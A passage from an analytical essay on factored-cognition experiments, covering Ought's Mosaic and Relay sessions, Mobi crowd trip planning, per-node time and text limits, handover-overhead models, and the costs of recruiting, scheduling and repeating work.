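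Mobi's software also lists the requirements that the current itinerary violates, and it can do this without interpreting them. If the requester asks for two hours of "cool artsy things", workers label each activity that fits, and the software adds up the hours. In an isolated tree, a participant who saw only labels and durations could do the same job.

To test these alerts, Zhang and colleagues had crowds plan trips in eight American cities, once with the alerts and once without. With the alerts, crowds needed an average of 16.5 contributions to first satisfy all the requester's countable requirements, compared with at least 39.5 without them. The true average without alerts is higher because some of those itineraries never satisfied everything. Workers earned 15 cents per contribution, however small, so reaching that point cost about $2.50 with the alerts and at least $5.90 without.

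In one case, workers without alerts broke a requirement that the Chicago itinerary had already met, and left it broken for a long time. They could all see the itinerary, so showing everyone the whole plan evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a conflict.

Workers did use what others had done, and 72% of their edits to suggestions changed someone else's idea. Seventeen people contributed to the New York trip. They suggested 35 activities, and the final itinerary kept 11, which came from six people. The whole plan cost $9.60.

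Mobi doesn't tell us how much people gain from seeing the whole plan, because workers saw it in both conditions. Nor can we compare its results directly with Turkomatic's, since the tasks were different. A fairer test would use the same trips and the same total working time in three conditions:

- everyone sees the whole itinerary
- each person sees one part, and the group decides which parts to compare
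- each person sees one part, but software lists violated requirements as it does in Mobi.

If the third group did nearly as well as the first, the main difficulty for isolated workers would be noticing conflicts. If it did much worse, the main difficulty would more likely be resolving them.

### What the asker hasn't said

Ought's question "Which airbnb should I stay at?" can't be answered without knowing more about the person asking. For example, one flat might cost €95 a night and be 10 minutes from a conference, while another costs €80 and is 40 minutes away, which adds an hour of travel each day. If nothing else matters, the second is better for someone who would give up an hour a day to save €15, and otherwise the first is. A group that has established the prices and travel times still needs to know whether the person would make that trade.

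The group could ask how much an hour is worth to the traveller, but that may be hard to answer. "Would you travel an extra hour a day to save €15?" is easier, but the group can ask it only after working out the prices and times. The need for a follow-up question therefore often becomes clear to participants deep in the tree, while the asker is in contact with those at the top. Ought allowed for a limited number of follow-up questions. If 40 participants could each ask one, the asker might spend longer replying than it would take to choose a flat.

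Participants can ration the questions by passing each one up the tree with the answer that would change the verdict. The person at the top can then drop questions that make no difference. For example, if both flats are on the ground floor, it doesn't matter whether the traveller can manage stairs. The reply also has to reach everyone it affects. If the traveller says she is bringing a small child, that changes the best choice of restaurants, flights and day trips as well as the choice of flat.

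Mobi's trial with real travellers shows how much people leave out of their instructions. Zhang and colleagues had crowds plan trips for ten people who were about to visit a large American city. All ten said their itinerary met most or all of their stated requirements, but one was afraid of bungee jumping, another was too young for the wine activity, and a third found "far far far too much packed into a single day". Seven of the ten never changed their instructions or added notes, although they had over a week to do so.

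The researchers then added two travellers' complaints to the list of things to fix, and within a few contributions the workers had removed or rearranged the offending activities. These travellers apparently found it easier to react to a concrete plan than to state every preference in advance. In a decomposition experiment, the experimenter could likewise show the asker a draft and ask what is wrong with it, but would have to limit this help, because an asker who corrects enough drafts has evaluated the plan herself.

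### Scoring the evaluation of a plan

No published experiment seems to have had isolated people judge whole plans through a tree of sub-questions and compared their judgements with a solo evaluator's. Ought proposed suitable tasks but reported no results for them. Mobi's workers made plans together, and the travellers judged them. Anyone who runs such an experiment will have to decide how to score it, because there is usually no known correct verdict on a plan.

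An experimenter can plant flaws. She takes a sound plan, changes one detail, and sees whether the group finds the problem. The group must also judge the original version, since a group that condemns every plan will find all the planted flaws. Results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the plan | Group in isolated nodes | One person with the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| One part is bad, such as a flat with no heating in winter | Rejects 18 of 20 | Rejects 17 of 20 |
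| Two good parts conflict, such as a late flight and an early deadline for keys | Rejects 7 of 20 | Rejects 15 of 20 |
| No planted flaw | Rejects 4 of 20 | Rejects 3 of 20 |

The group does worse than the solo evaluator only on flaws where parts of the plan conflict. Averaging the first two rows would hide this, giving 63% of flaws found for the group and 80% for the solo evaluator. An experimenter who plants only obvious local flaws would also miss it and conclude that decomposition works well.

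Planted flaws can't show whether a group would find a problem the experimenter hadn't thought of. Some rejections of the "sound" plans may also be correct, so somebody should read the reasons for each rejection before counting it as a false alarm.

Judging plans by their later outcomes avoids relying on the experimenter's imagination, but outcomes depend a lot on luck. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of success and another has a 60% chance, and somebody carries out each once. The better plan succeeds while the worse one fails only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4). The reverse happens 12% of the time, and both plans have the same outcome in the remaining 56%. The experimenter would need many plans to tell good evaluations from bad ones.

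People also usually carry out only the plan they prefer, so nobody learns how the rejected one would have gone. They also change plans along the way. Three of Mobi's ten travellers followed their itinerary or used ideas from it on a real trip, and one of them mostly kept to the plan but had to change every restaurant. Changes like these make it hard to tell how much the plan contributed to a good trip.

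Agreement with experts is quicker to measure. Several experienced planners read the whole plan and give a verdict, and the experimenter counts how often the group agrees with them. The experts have to judge separately so that their agreement with each other can serve as a reference point. If two experts agree on only 75% of plans, we can't expect a group to agree with either of them much more often. High agreement doesn't guarantee quality, because experts can all miss the same flaw, and they know no more than the group about a traveller's fear of heights. If the experts also listed the flaws they found, the experimenter could check whether the group reached the same verdict for different reasons.

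The asker can supply the missing preferences by rating the plan herself, but she has to rate the plan as a whole. Mobi's travellers rated individual activities 4.03 out of 5 on average. The traveller with the overfull day called the ideas "all totally interesting", and so could have given every activity a high mark even though nobody could have completed the day.

Of these methods, planted conflicts seem the best place to start, because an experimenter can easily make many of them and vary how many parts each one involves. A judge who is allowed to read about only two activities at a time could find the problem with the keys, but could also approve all 55 pairs in an eleven-activity day without learning that the day is too full.

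## Limits on each person's time and text

If a judge may read about only two activities at a time, some faults in a travel plan become almost impossible to find. When time limits are short, people also spend much of each turn working out what they have to do. Experimenters still impose these limits because they would learn little about decomposition without them.

### Why limit people at all

Suppose a group has to decide whether a reviewer preferred a band's new album to its last one, with no limits on each person's time or text. The first person would sensibly read the whole review and answer. The group gets the right answer, but one person has done the whole task. This is harder to notice in a large tree, where one participant might work on a node for three hours while the others contribute a few facts.

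Long turns also let people develop understanding that nobody else can inspect. Someone who works on a question for three hours forms impressions, drops ideas and comes to trust some sources more than others, but writes down only some of this. If the answer is wrong, others may not be able to tell why from the notes.

In a 2018 talk for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller combined two rules to prevent this: a different person works on each node, and each person has only a short time, such as 15 minutes. He said that together these rules guarantee that no unobserved state builds up over time. Both are needed, because someone who returns to a problem for 20 turns of 15 minutes spends five hours on it, and a new person can still build up unobserved state if given a week.

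"Guarantee" is a little too strong, because a person can form a wrong hunch within 15 minutes and leave it out of the notes. The rules only keep the amount of hidden reasoning behind each step small. The argument also supports any limit well below the time one person would need for the whole task, not 15 minutes in particular.

Stuhlmüller accepted that making people write out their reasoning changes how they think. He was trying to record a kind of reasoning that people would endorse, not everyday reasoning. A critic could reply that some good judgement is hard to write down, such as an experienced doctor's sense that a patient is more ill than the test results suggest. If so, groups will do worse under a limit, and the experiments should be able to measure how much worse, but only if the limit leaves people enough time to understand the question.

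### Four limits that control different things

Experimenters can limit people in several ways, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-node time limit | 15 minutes for each node | One long stretch of private work | One person working on many nodes of the same tree |
| Budget | Three hours for a node and everything below it | A tree that grows without end | One person using all three hours |
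| Text limit | 400 characters in and out of each node | Reading a whole document in one node | Hours of thought about those 400 characters |
| Exposure cap | 15 minutes per person on any one top question | Learning the problem over many visits | Skimming a whole document in one visit |

Mosaic gave each node a time budget, and Ought found that groups needed shared norms for using it, for example on whether people should use all their time or return what they can't use well. Participants proposed norms but did not yet follow them consistently.

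Overhead is the group's total person-time divided by one person's time on the same task. If everyone uses up the whole time budget, an easy question takes as long as a hard one, and the measured overhead mostly reflects how much time the experimenter allowed.

### The Mosaic sessions of 2018

Ought held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions over about two months in late 2018. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. All but one session used SAT reading questions, and all but the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per node. The sessions took about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy. This was about half of the roughly 100 hours that Ought reported for Mosaic and Relay together.

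In earlier internal trials, Ought asked people to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It replaced this with a "no holds barred" rule that let participants do anything the software allowed. This makes taking part simpler and results easier to interpret, because the limits no longer depend on each person's self-restraint.

Ought wrote that groups took "at least 1-2 hours" on questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, but it didn't specify whether it meant elapsed time or person-time, and the difference is large. The second session, in which participants worked on five questions, gives an idea of the range. The estimates below pair the shorter group time with the shorter solo time, and the longer group time with the longer solo time.

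| What "1-2 hours" might mean | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Person-time | At least 12 |
| Elapsed time, with seven to ten people spread evenly over five questions | At least 17 to 24 |
| Elapsed time, with the whole group on one question | At least 84 to 120 |

Elapsed time seems more likely, because Ought explained that the groups solved only a few questions because the sessions lasted just an hour. But person-time is also possible. If half of a session went on discussion, seven people had only three and a half person-hours for five questions, so at one to two person-hours per question they would also have finished only a few.

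The second session also shows why a per-node limit can't replace an exposure cap. Mosaic distributed work evenly across the five top questions. A person who worked for the full hour in 90-second turns would have had 40 turns, or eight turns and 12 minutes on each question, which is longer than one person needs to answer it. Even if discussion took up half the hour, six minutes per question would remain. Participants saw each question in fragments, so they learned less than a solo reader would in the same time, but they could still have learned quite a lot.

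Participants who kept returning to the same five trees were not truly isolated, so the session couldn't test isolation as Ought (2018) had planned that summer.

Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions from the sessions. Factored cognition seemed to Stuhlmüller "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and he thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

### "Limit bandwidth, not time"

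Ought summed up one lesson of the sessions as "Limit bandwidth, not time". The 90-second limit forced people to split up their work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters of input and output per node, and Mosaic gained a feature for this. A person can read 400 characters in about 20 seconds, then take as long as they need to write a clear sub-question.

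Limiting how much text each person can read suits reading questions because their difficulty comes from the text. A judge who has seen only 400 characters of a review can't work out the rest by thinking harder. Later, in the album-review game described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), judges could read 650 characters.

Small changes to a text limit can have large effects on the size of a tree. Suppose a group has to look through a whole review of 5,000 characters, and each node may contain 400 characters in total. If the question takes up 80 of them and the answer another 80, then 240 remain for the material. Reading the review takes 21 nodes. Each produces an answer of 80 characters, and the next person can read three such answers at a time, so combining them takes another 7, then 3, then 1. The tree has 32 nodes. The same calculation for other limits gives:

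| Text limit | Nodes that read the review | Nodes that combine answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 characters | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| 650 characters | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 800 characters | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Doubling the limit from 400 to 800 characters cuts the number of nodes by more than two thirds. It also reduces how many times people summarise each other's summaries, and a detail can disappear each time. More time would not have helped the film-review judges whose 200-character rebuttals left out the crucial context.

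A text limit works much less well for puzzles. The Project Euler problem about cubes whose digits form other cubes is just over 300 characters long. Under a limit of 400 characters, the first person could read the whole problem, work on it alone for five hours and reply with the answer, all without breaking the limit.

Even for reading questions, a text limit does not fully control how much of the text a person knows. People may recognise the text or find it online. Someone who visits ten nodes of 400 characters each could see most of a 5,000-character review. A 50-character message can also contain a pointer to a whole chapter, so the limit has to count whatever a person opens as well as the message itself.

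Character count is also an imperfect measure of information. Ought pointed out that part of the extra text some judges saw in the film-review experiment was template wording that gave them no new information. An experimenter comparing two kinds of node should therefore keep both the character count and the amount of evidence the same.

Stuhlmüller's talk gave two further reasons to keep messages short, both related to AI. First, short messages make the work easier to automate. The simplest kind of automation reuses an earlier person's action whenever exactly the same situation comes up again, which will happen more often with a one-line question than with a full page. Second, short messages reduce one class of security problem, because they have less room for anything that could manipulate the reader. Ought still expected the best amount of text to be at least slightly more than the one or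 two sentences in the talk's examples, and wanted experiments with people to help settle it.

A sensible compromise is to combine a tight text limit with a loose time limit. With limits of 400 characters and 15 minutes, people don't have to hurry but can't spend an afternoon on one node. For puzzles, the time limit has to be the main constraint.

### How much time a handover takes

When a new person takes over, part of the turn goes on reading what others have done and writing for the next person. Only the remaining time advances the task. If the limit is *L* minutes, reading takes *r* and writing takes *w*, then a task that needs *T* minutes of progress requires

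*N* = *T* / (*L* − *r* − *w*)

people, rounded up, and a total of *N* × *L* minutes.

If a task takes 60 minutes of work and each person also spends 4 minutes reading and 2 minutes writing, a ten-minute turn leaves 4 minutes for progress, so the task needs 15 people and 150 minutes in total. A fifteen-minute turn leaves 9 minutes for progress, so 7 people can finish in a total of 105 minutes.

| Limit per node | Useful time | People | Total time | Overhead |
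|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | None | Never finishes | – | – |
| 7 minutes | 1 minute | 60 | 420 minutes | 7.0 |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 240 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 | 150 minutes | 2.5 |
| 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 7 | 105 minutes | 1.75 |
| 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 5 | 100 minutes | 1.67 |
| 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 3 | 90 minutes | 1.5 |

Extending the limit from 7 to 10 minutes saves 270 minutes in total, while extending it from 15 to 30 saves only 15. Bad notes also add more time when nodes are short. If reading takes one minute longer than expected, the ten-minute chain takes 20 people and 200 minutes, 50 minutes more than planned. The fifteen-minute chain takes 8 people and 120 minutes, 15 minutes more than planned.

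If a group fails with seven-minute nodes, an experimenter who hasn't measured reading and writing time can't tell whether the task was hard to split or people had no time left to work on it. The experimenter can easily check this beforehand by giving several people a typical set of notes and timing how long they take to understand it. The limit can then be set to at least two or three times the combined reading and writing time.

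The model leaves out some drawbacks, such as repeated work and misunderstandings. It also leaves out the possibility that a new person will notice a mistake the last one kept overlooking.

### When the notes keep growing

So far, reading takes the same time in every turn. In practice, each person in a chain usually adds something, so the next person has more to read. Suppose reading takes 4 minutes for the first person and half a minute longer for each person after that. In a ten-minute node, the first person has 4 useful minutes, the second has 3.5, and the eighth has half a minute. The ninth has none. The chain has then completed

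4 + 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 18

minutes of a 60-minute task, and it will never complete more, however many people join. With fifteen-minute nodes, the same notes slow the chain down but don't stop it in time to matter. It finishes with nine people and 135 minutes, compared with seven people and 105 minutes when the notes stay short.

In general, if the first person has *u* useful minutes and each later person has *g* minutes less than the one before, the most work a chain can do is about

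*u*² / (2*g*) + *u* / 2.

For long chains, the first term dominates, so doubling the useful time roughly quadruples the size of the largest task the chain can finish. A group might therefore fail completely at ten minutes per node and succeed easily at fifteen. Some players in the ten-minute Relay trial spent their whole turn reading, as the model predicts for late turns in a long chain.

Groups can avoid this by using some turns to shorten the notes. Suppose three people work on the task and a fourth then cuts the notes back to their original length. The fourth person needs 5.5 minutes to read them, which leaves 4.5 minutes for rewriting. Each cycle of four people completes 10.5 minutes of the task, so the ten-minute chain can finish in 220 minutes with 22 people. This takes nearly four times as long as one person working alone, but it works if nobody deletes something a later person needs.

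A tree controls the growth of notes differently. Someone who receives a sub-question reads only that question, not the history of the whole problem. But whoever asked the sub-questions has to read all the answers, so the time limit restricts how many one person can ask. Suppose a person with 90 seconds needs 10 seconds to read the question and 20 to write the reply. If each sub-question takes 20 seconds to write and its answer takes 10 seconds to read, the person has time for only two, and none left to think about how to split the question well.

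### Whether the clock should stop

People in a tree also have to wait for answers. Suppose the top person has 15 minutes and needs two answers in sequence, each taking 20 minutes to arrive. If her clock keeps running while she waits, her time runs out before the first answer arrives. The entire tree would have to finish within her 15 minutes, so delegating anything substantial would be pointless.

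Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the multiplication example to introduce three solutions: stopping the person's clock, replacing her, or having her write a program in advance.

If the clock stopped while the top person waited, she would have 40 minutes to think about the question without using any of her limit. This option takes the least work, because nobody new has to read the notes, but it weakens the per-node limit most for people at the top of large trees, because they wait longest. The experimenter could give her nodes from unrelated trees while she waits, which would leave her less time to think about the original question but wouldn't prevent it. Mosaic's time budgets came close to stopping the clock, because they counted only the time people spent working on a node.

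If somebody new takes over instead, they don't have the first person's unwritten thoughts, which Ought considered probably acceptable as long as people could leave notes. The number of handovers depends on how people ask their questions. Asking two sub-questions in sequence requires three people at the node, but asking both at once requires only two, because one successor can read both answers. In the multiplication of 351 by 5019, asking for the first two products together reduces the number of people in the whole tree from seven to six. The addition still has to wait until those products arrive.

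If the top person writes a program in advance, such as "add these three numbers" or "choose the cheaper flat", she can leave, and nobody has to wait. Programmers call this tail-recursive, which here means that no human work remains at a node once its sub-answers come back. It works only if she can predict the kind of answers she will get. If she asks when the band's previous album came out and the answer is that the review mentions two earlier albums, her program can't process that answer. It could pass the problem to another person, but then the experimenter again has to replace people.

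Ought's taxonomy also describes an arrangement in which each person performs only one action at a node. Each person would have up to 15 minutes to make a single change, such as asking one sub-question, and would then leave for good. No one would have to wait, and the record would contain the exact state of the node before and after each action. But a new person would have to read the node for every action, so handovers would take the most time under this arrangement. Stuhlmüller assumed in his talk that choosing a single action would take at most a few minutes, but a node that needs ten actions would still need ten people.

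Researchers should report whether the clock could be stopped, because this changes what a per-node limit means. If it could, a person with a fifteen-minute limit could also think privately for an hour while the clock was stopped.

### Experiments that vary the size of the pieces

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris (bshlgrs) asked how much the slowdown in a relay depends on the length of each turn. He thought ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns would be quite a bit easier than ten-minute ones. The handover model predicts the same pattern, but it assumes reading and writing times that only an experiment can measure.

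The closest experiment is a comparison of whole tasks with small pieces, which Cheng, Teevan and colleagues described in *Break It Down* (2015). They gave 110 people one of three kinds of task:

| Task | As a whole | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up ten prices on a receipt | See one price at a time and add it to a running total |
| Sorting | Put seven lists of numbers in order by how many odd numbers each contains | Compare two lists at a time |
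| Transcription | Type out about 30 seconds of an audiobook | Type out five short clips |

Each participant did one kind of task both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. Overall, working in pieces took longer but led to fewer errors. Without interruptions, the receipt task took about 42 seconds longer in pieces, though the difference seems to be nearer 19 seconds in the paper's regression. Sorting also took significantly longer in pieces, but transcription did not, perhaps because people already stop and start a recording when they type it out. On average, 77% of participants found the pieces easier.

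Cheng and colleagues suggested that the extra steps helped people by letting them record some of their thinking instead of holding it all in their heads. Someone adding ten prices mentally can lose track, but typing each running total limits the loss to one step. If this explanation is right, splitting a task can improve accuracy even for someone working alone, and some of the time it takes is useful.

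The interruptions were small sums that appeared eight times, roughly ten seconds apart. They significantly slowed people who were adding up the whole receipt, while tasks split into pieces took about the same time with or without them. The evidence for a general difference was weak, though (p < 0.10).

These results provide little evidence about handovers between strangers, because the same person did every piece of a task. Participants didn't have to explain anything to anyone, and the researchers had chosen how to split each task. There was also no time limit on a piece. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it can't show how the effect of splitting changes at sizes in between. It would be easy to extend, though, because a running total contains everything the next person needs to know. Researchers could repeat the receipt task with ten strangers to measure the effect of the handovers,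 then try two, three or five prices per person.

Small pieces take extra time partly because people have to switch between kinds of work. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people doing a sequence of small writing tasks finished simple ones faster when the previous task was of the same type. A tree that gives someone a question about a date, then one about tone, then a sum may therefore be slower than one that gives each person several similar questions in a row. Grouping similar questions needn't increase contamination if they come from different trees.

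In *How Micro Is Your Tasking?*, the software manager yegor256 (2017) reports trying tasks from 10 hours down to 15 minutes and settling on 30 minutes, because switching between smaller tasks became too annoying. This anecdote includes no measurements and concerns people who know what they are building, but it agrees with the model's prediction that overhead rises quickly once pieces become short.

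### Varying time without splitting the task

An experimenter should also know how much difference time makes to one person. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a project in which Ought and researchers at the University of Oxford collected more than 25,000 judgements. In one task, people judged comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and then had another 180 seconds. In the other task, they judged whether political statements were true and could search the web, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

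People became more confident with time, and their slow judgements were significantly more accurate than their fast ones, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected. One reason may be that people could stop before the time limit if a question was very easy or seemed hopeless, so some "slow" judgements took 30 seconds or less. People may also have been less willing to change an answer once they had committed to it.

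This matters for decomposition because a time limit restricts people only if they would have used more time and gained from it. If one person does nearly as well in 15 seconds as in four minutes, a group with 15-second nodes can do well without splitting anything. For future work, Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that require more thought and research, and on which a little more work gives a slightly better answer, advice that also applies to choosing tasks for a tree. Before recruiting a group, an experimenter can test individuals at several time limits and drop the task if their accuracy hardly changes.

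### A test of the per-node limit alone

No published decomposition experiment appears to have varied the per-node limit while keeping everything else the same. Ought dropped the time limit in its last Mosaic session of 2018, but it had already run six sessions with the software, so any improvement could have come from practice. The film-review experiment varied the depth of the trees and, to some extent, the amount of text, but not the time. Relay and Mosaic used different limits, but also different tasks, software and participants.

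Such an experiment has to keep either the number of people or the total time fixed, since a longer limit with the same number of people also means more total time. Fixing the total time seems better, because otherwise the groups with longer turns would have an obvious advantage. For the 60-minute task with 6 minutes of reading and writing per turn, a total of about 150 minutes would give:

| Limit per node | Number of turns | Useful time in total | Prediction if handovers are the only cost |
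|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 18 | 36 minutes | Fails |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 60 minutes | Just finishes |
| 15 minutes | 10 | 90 minutes | Finishes with time to spare |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 120 minutes | Finishes with time to spare |

If groups with fifteen-minute turns still failed, reading and writing time could not fully explain the failure. The experimenters would then have to look for other causes, such as nobody having a needed idea within a single turn, or people failing to put what they know into their notes.

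Success with thirty-minute turns would be harder to interpret. Someone who works twice as fast as average could solve a 60-minute puzzle in one turn, without using anybody's notes. Paul Christiano has speculated about a tree in which each person works for a day. Turns that long would avoid almost all the overhead of handovers, but testing them would require tasks that take one person much longer than a day. The experimenters should also give the 60-minute puzzle to people who work alone for 8, 10, 15 or 30 minutes, to find out how often somebody solves it within a single turn.

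## Recruiting, coordinating and waiting for people

Comparing four per-node time limits on a single 60-minute puzzle takes 48 turns (18, 15, 10 and 5 for the four limits), and therefore 48 people if nobody may see the puzzle twice. Ought's sessions in 2018 had seven to ten participants. An experimenter who can't find enough people has to run smaller trees, let people return to the same tree, or wait longer for answers, and each of these affects how the result can be interpreted.

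### From volunteers to contractors

Ought's first participants were volunteers who already knew the research. Stuhlmüller defended this choice in an online comment. He thought it was easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question being studied, and he wanted the early sessions to improve the set-up, which changed from week to week. He thought scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake.

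Success with such volunteers is hard to generalise, because they understood why the limits existed and wanted the experiment to be useful. Their failures are more informative, because if people who have thought about decomposition for years can't split a question, strangers probably can't either.

In 2019 Ought began hiring contractors at $25 an hour. It wanted people who would work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, since participants needed time to become skilled. It soon received more applications than it could manage and temporarily took down the advertisement. By October, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week, about three times the total hours of all seven Mosaic sessions in 2018.

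At the advertised wage, 150 hours cost $3,750. The hours average about two and a half per person, half the minimum Ought had asked for.

The contractors worked in turns, at times that suited them. In a live session, a sub-question can go to somebody immediately, but people have to finish the whole tree within the hour. Turn-based work removes that limit, but each step has to wait until a suitable person logs in.

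### Hours of work and hours of waiting

Somebody has to decide who works on which node. In July 2018, Ought planned to have a human manager assign work to about five participants, but this was harder than expected. With ten people who each spend 90 seconds on a node, someone needs a new node every nine seconds on average, and the manager has to remember which nodes are taken and which are still waiting for answers. Ought replaced the manager with scheduling software that never gave two people the same node at once, made sure sub-questions were finished before their parents, and spread the work evenly across the top questions.

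Spreading the work evenly across questions can leave all of them unfinished when time is short. Suppose five questions need two person-hours each and the group has seven person-hours in total. If each question gets 1.4 person-hours, the group finishes none of them. If the scheduler assigned work on one question at a time, the group could finish three, but people would then see many pieces of the same question in quick succession.

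Ought also considered letting participants make these decisions inside the tree, by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" This would test whether a group can reason about its own use of time, but answering them would use up some of that time.

Even perfect scheduling can't remove every delay. Suppose a tree has five levels, each person above the bottom asks three sub-questions at once, and somebody later returns to combine the answers. The longest path has nine visits: four on the way down, one at the bottom and four on the way back up. At 15 minutes per visit, the tree takes at least 2¼ hours, however many people help. If each visit also waits four hours for a worker, the path takes about 38 hours.

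The whole tree has 121 nodes and needs 161 visits, or about 40 person-hours. The table shows what happens if a group works through the tree level by level and everyone is paid to stay until the end.

| People present | Elapsed time | Paid time | Share of paid time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5¼ hours | 52.5 hours | 77% |
| 27 | 2¾ hours | 74.25 hours | 54% |
| 81 | 2¼ hours | 182.25 hours | 22% |

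The tree needs 81 people only for the quarter of an hour when all the bottom questions are open. Using 81 people instead of 27 saves half an hour but adds 108 paid hours.

Delays are much longer if people ask their sub-questions one at a time, as a judge does when choosing each question based on the last answer. Each of the 40 people above the bottom level then needs four visits instead of two. The whole tree takes 241 visits, which must happen one after another, and with four-hour waits it takes about 43 days.

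Something like this may have happened in Ought's album-review game, where one tree ran for over two months without reaching a verdict. Ought called it an extreme example and reported that it had 42 sub-questions and that 22 participants worked on 195 assignments. Ought did not report how long the assignments took, but if they averaged 15 minutes, they took about 49 hours in total, or around 3% of the elapsed time.

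Judges who asked follow-up questions had to wait for the results, so much of the work had to happen in order. If all 195 assignments had been done one after another, an average wait of about seven hours each would account for the two months. More participants might have shortened the waits, but the judges would still have had to ask their questions in sequence.

An unfinished tree is weak evidence against judging in pieces, since nobody knows what the verdict would have been. But leaving unfinished trees out of the results can inflate the success rate, because difficult disputes probably produce larger trees, which are less likely to finish. Suppose 12 of 20 trees finish and 10 of those have the right verdict, a success rate of 83%. If the other eight would have done no better than a coin flip, the rate for all 20 is 70%. Experimenters should therefore set a deadline in advance and report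 how many trees missed it.

### Paying people to wait

Paying workers a small fee to be on call may shorten the waits. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid Mechanical Turk workers to be on call while they did other jobs, and alerted them with a chime and a pop-up message when a task arrived. If the maximum wait was under ten minutes, about half the workers responded within two seconds and roughly three quarters within three. With maximum waits of 10 or 30 minutes, between a third and a half never completed the task.

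A three-cent bonus for responding quickly largely solved this problem for the ten-minute wait. In a second experiment, 61% of workers with the bonus responded within two seconds, compared with 25% of those without it, and about 86% completed the task.

Keeping one person on call cost about 30 cents an hour. At the 86% response rate, an experimenter would need about 32 people on call to get 27 responses, which would cost less than $10 an hour. Paying 27 contractors $25 an hour to be present would cost $675 an hour.

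But the task in these experiments was to click on the verbs in a paragraph, which anyone can start within seconds. A participant in a tree needs training first, and comes to each node from an unrelated job. The group that Bernstein and colleagues found easy to keep on call was also small, at 8 to 15 people. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012) described most such systems as prototypes whose developers hadn't tried to understand how they would work at large scale.

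Calling people in quickly is also different from making them work quickly. Bernstein and colleagues reported that short time limits stressed workers and led to poor results, and Ought likewise found 90-second nodes frantic.

### Enough people to keep them apart

A week with 150 hours of work has room for 600 visits of 15 minutes, enough for three of the 121-node trees. But if each person may work on only one node of a tree, Ought's 60 participants couldn't complete even one, however many hours they worked.

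The 22 people who worked on the two-month tree averaged about nine assignments each. Some of them were presumably experts, who were supposed to know the whole review, so the average doesn't show how much the judges had learned.

Restricting people to trees they haven't seen also makes it harder to give them steady work. In the film-review experiment, Ought had to weigh contamination against steady work for participants, and generally chose to collect more judgments. A contractor who logs in and finds only trees she has already seen earns nothing and may quit, and the experiment then loses a trained worker. Running many unrelated trees at once helps because she can switch to one she hasn't seen.

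Asking people whether they are contaminated, as Ought did, catches only some cases. A participant will probably notice if she sees the same film title twice, but she may not realise that a harsh quotation in one node has made her expect a negative review in another.

An outside estimate from 2019 gives an idea of how many people a large system would need. It asked how many registered users a public website would need if it were to finish a tree within three hours at any time of the week. The estimate used these ranges:

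| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per tree | 15–300 | 157.5 |
| Actions per node | 1–5 | 3 |
| Share of a tree's nodes that one user can work on without contamination | 0.1–0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of users who are active | 0.1–0.7 | 0.4 |
| Actions per active user (read here as per day) | 1–10 | 5.5 |

The answer was between 600 and 36,000 users. The following formula is a reconstruction, not the original, but it fits the quantities. Divide the number of actions the tree needs by the number of useful actions that one registered user supplies, on average, in three hours (an eighth of a day):

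(157.5 × 3) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 5.5 × 0.125) ≈ 4,300 users.

If contamination didn't matter, about 1,700 users would be enough. If each user could work on only a tenth of a tree, the number would rise to about 17,000.

The person who made the estimate called it sloppy and warned that trees could take longer if many sub-questions had to wait for one another. In a five-level tree, nine visits of 15 minutes leave 45 minutes of the three hours, so each visit can wait an average of only five minutes for somebody to arrive. The formula does not include waiting, because it treats every node as available from the start.

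### Asking several people the same question

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or select the wrong answer by accident, so Ought began giving the same piece of work to several people and letting them vote. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

In the film-review experiment, each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments. If each judgment took five minutes, which is only a guess, a tree took over two and a half hours of work and cost about $66 at the contractors' wage. One person could probably read the review and judge the claim in five to ten minutes.

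Most of that time went to repeated judgments. With 4.2 steps per tree, judging each step once would have taken about 21 minutes, but Ought collected 7.5 judgments per step, almost twice its minimum of four. Without the extra judgments, Ought might not have learned how widely judges disagreed.

Repetition becomes far more expensive when people write their own sub-questions. In the 121-node tree, suppose three people work on each node and agree on the sub-questions before sending them out. The tree then takes three times as many people, 363 in all. If they don't agree first, and each of the three sends out three questions of their own, the top node produces nine sub-questions instead of three, and the same happens at every level below. The five levels then need

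3 + 27 + 243 + 2,187 + 19,683 = 22,143

pieces of work. The second method protects against a badly chosen split, because the three people may divide the question differently. The first is much cheaper, but everyone depends on the same sub-questions. An experimenter could compromise by repeating the split only near the top, where a mistake affects the most work.

### Strangers and practised teams

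Ought preferred a stable group, and an experiment with Mechanical Turk workers suggests that knowing your colleagues can help even within an hour. *Huddler* (Salehi, McCabe and colleagues, 2016) had teams of three or four write five short Google advertisements, with ten minutes for each. It kept some teams together and reshuffled the others after every advertisement.

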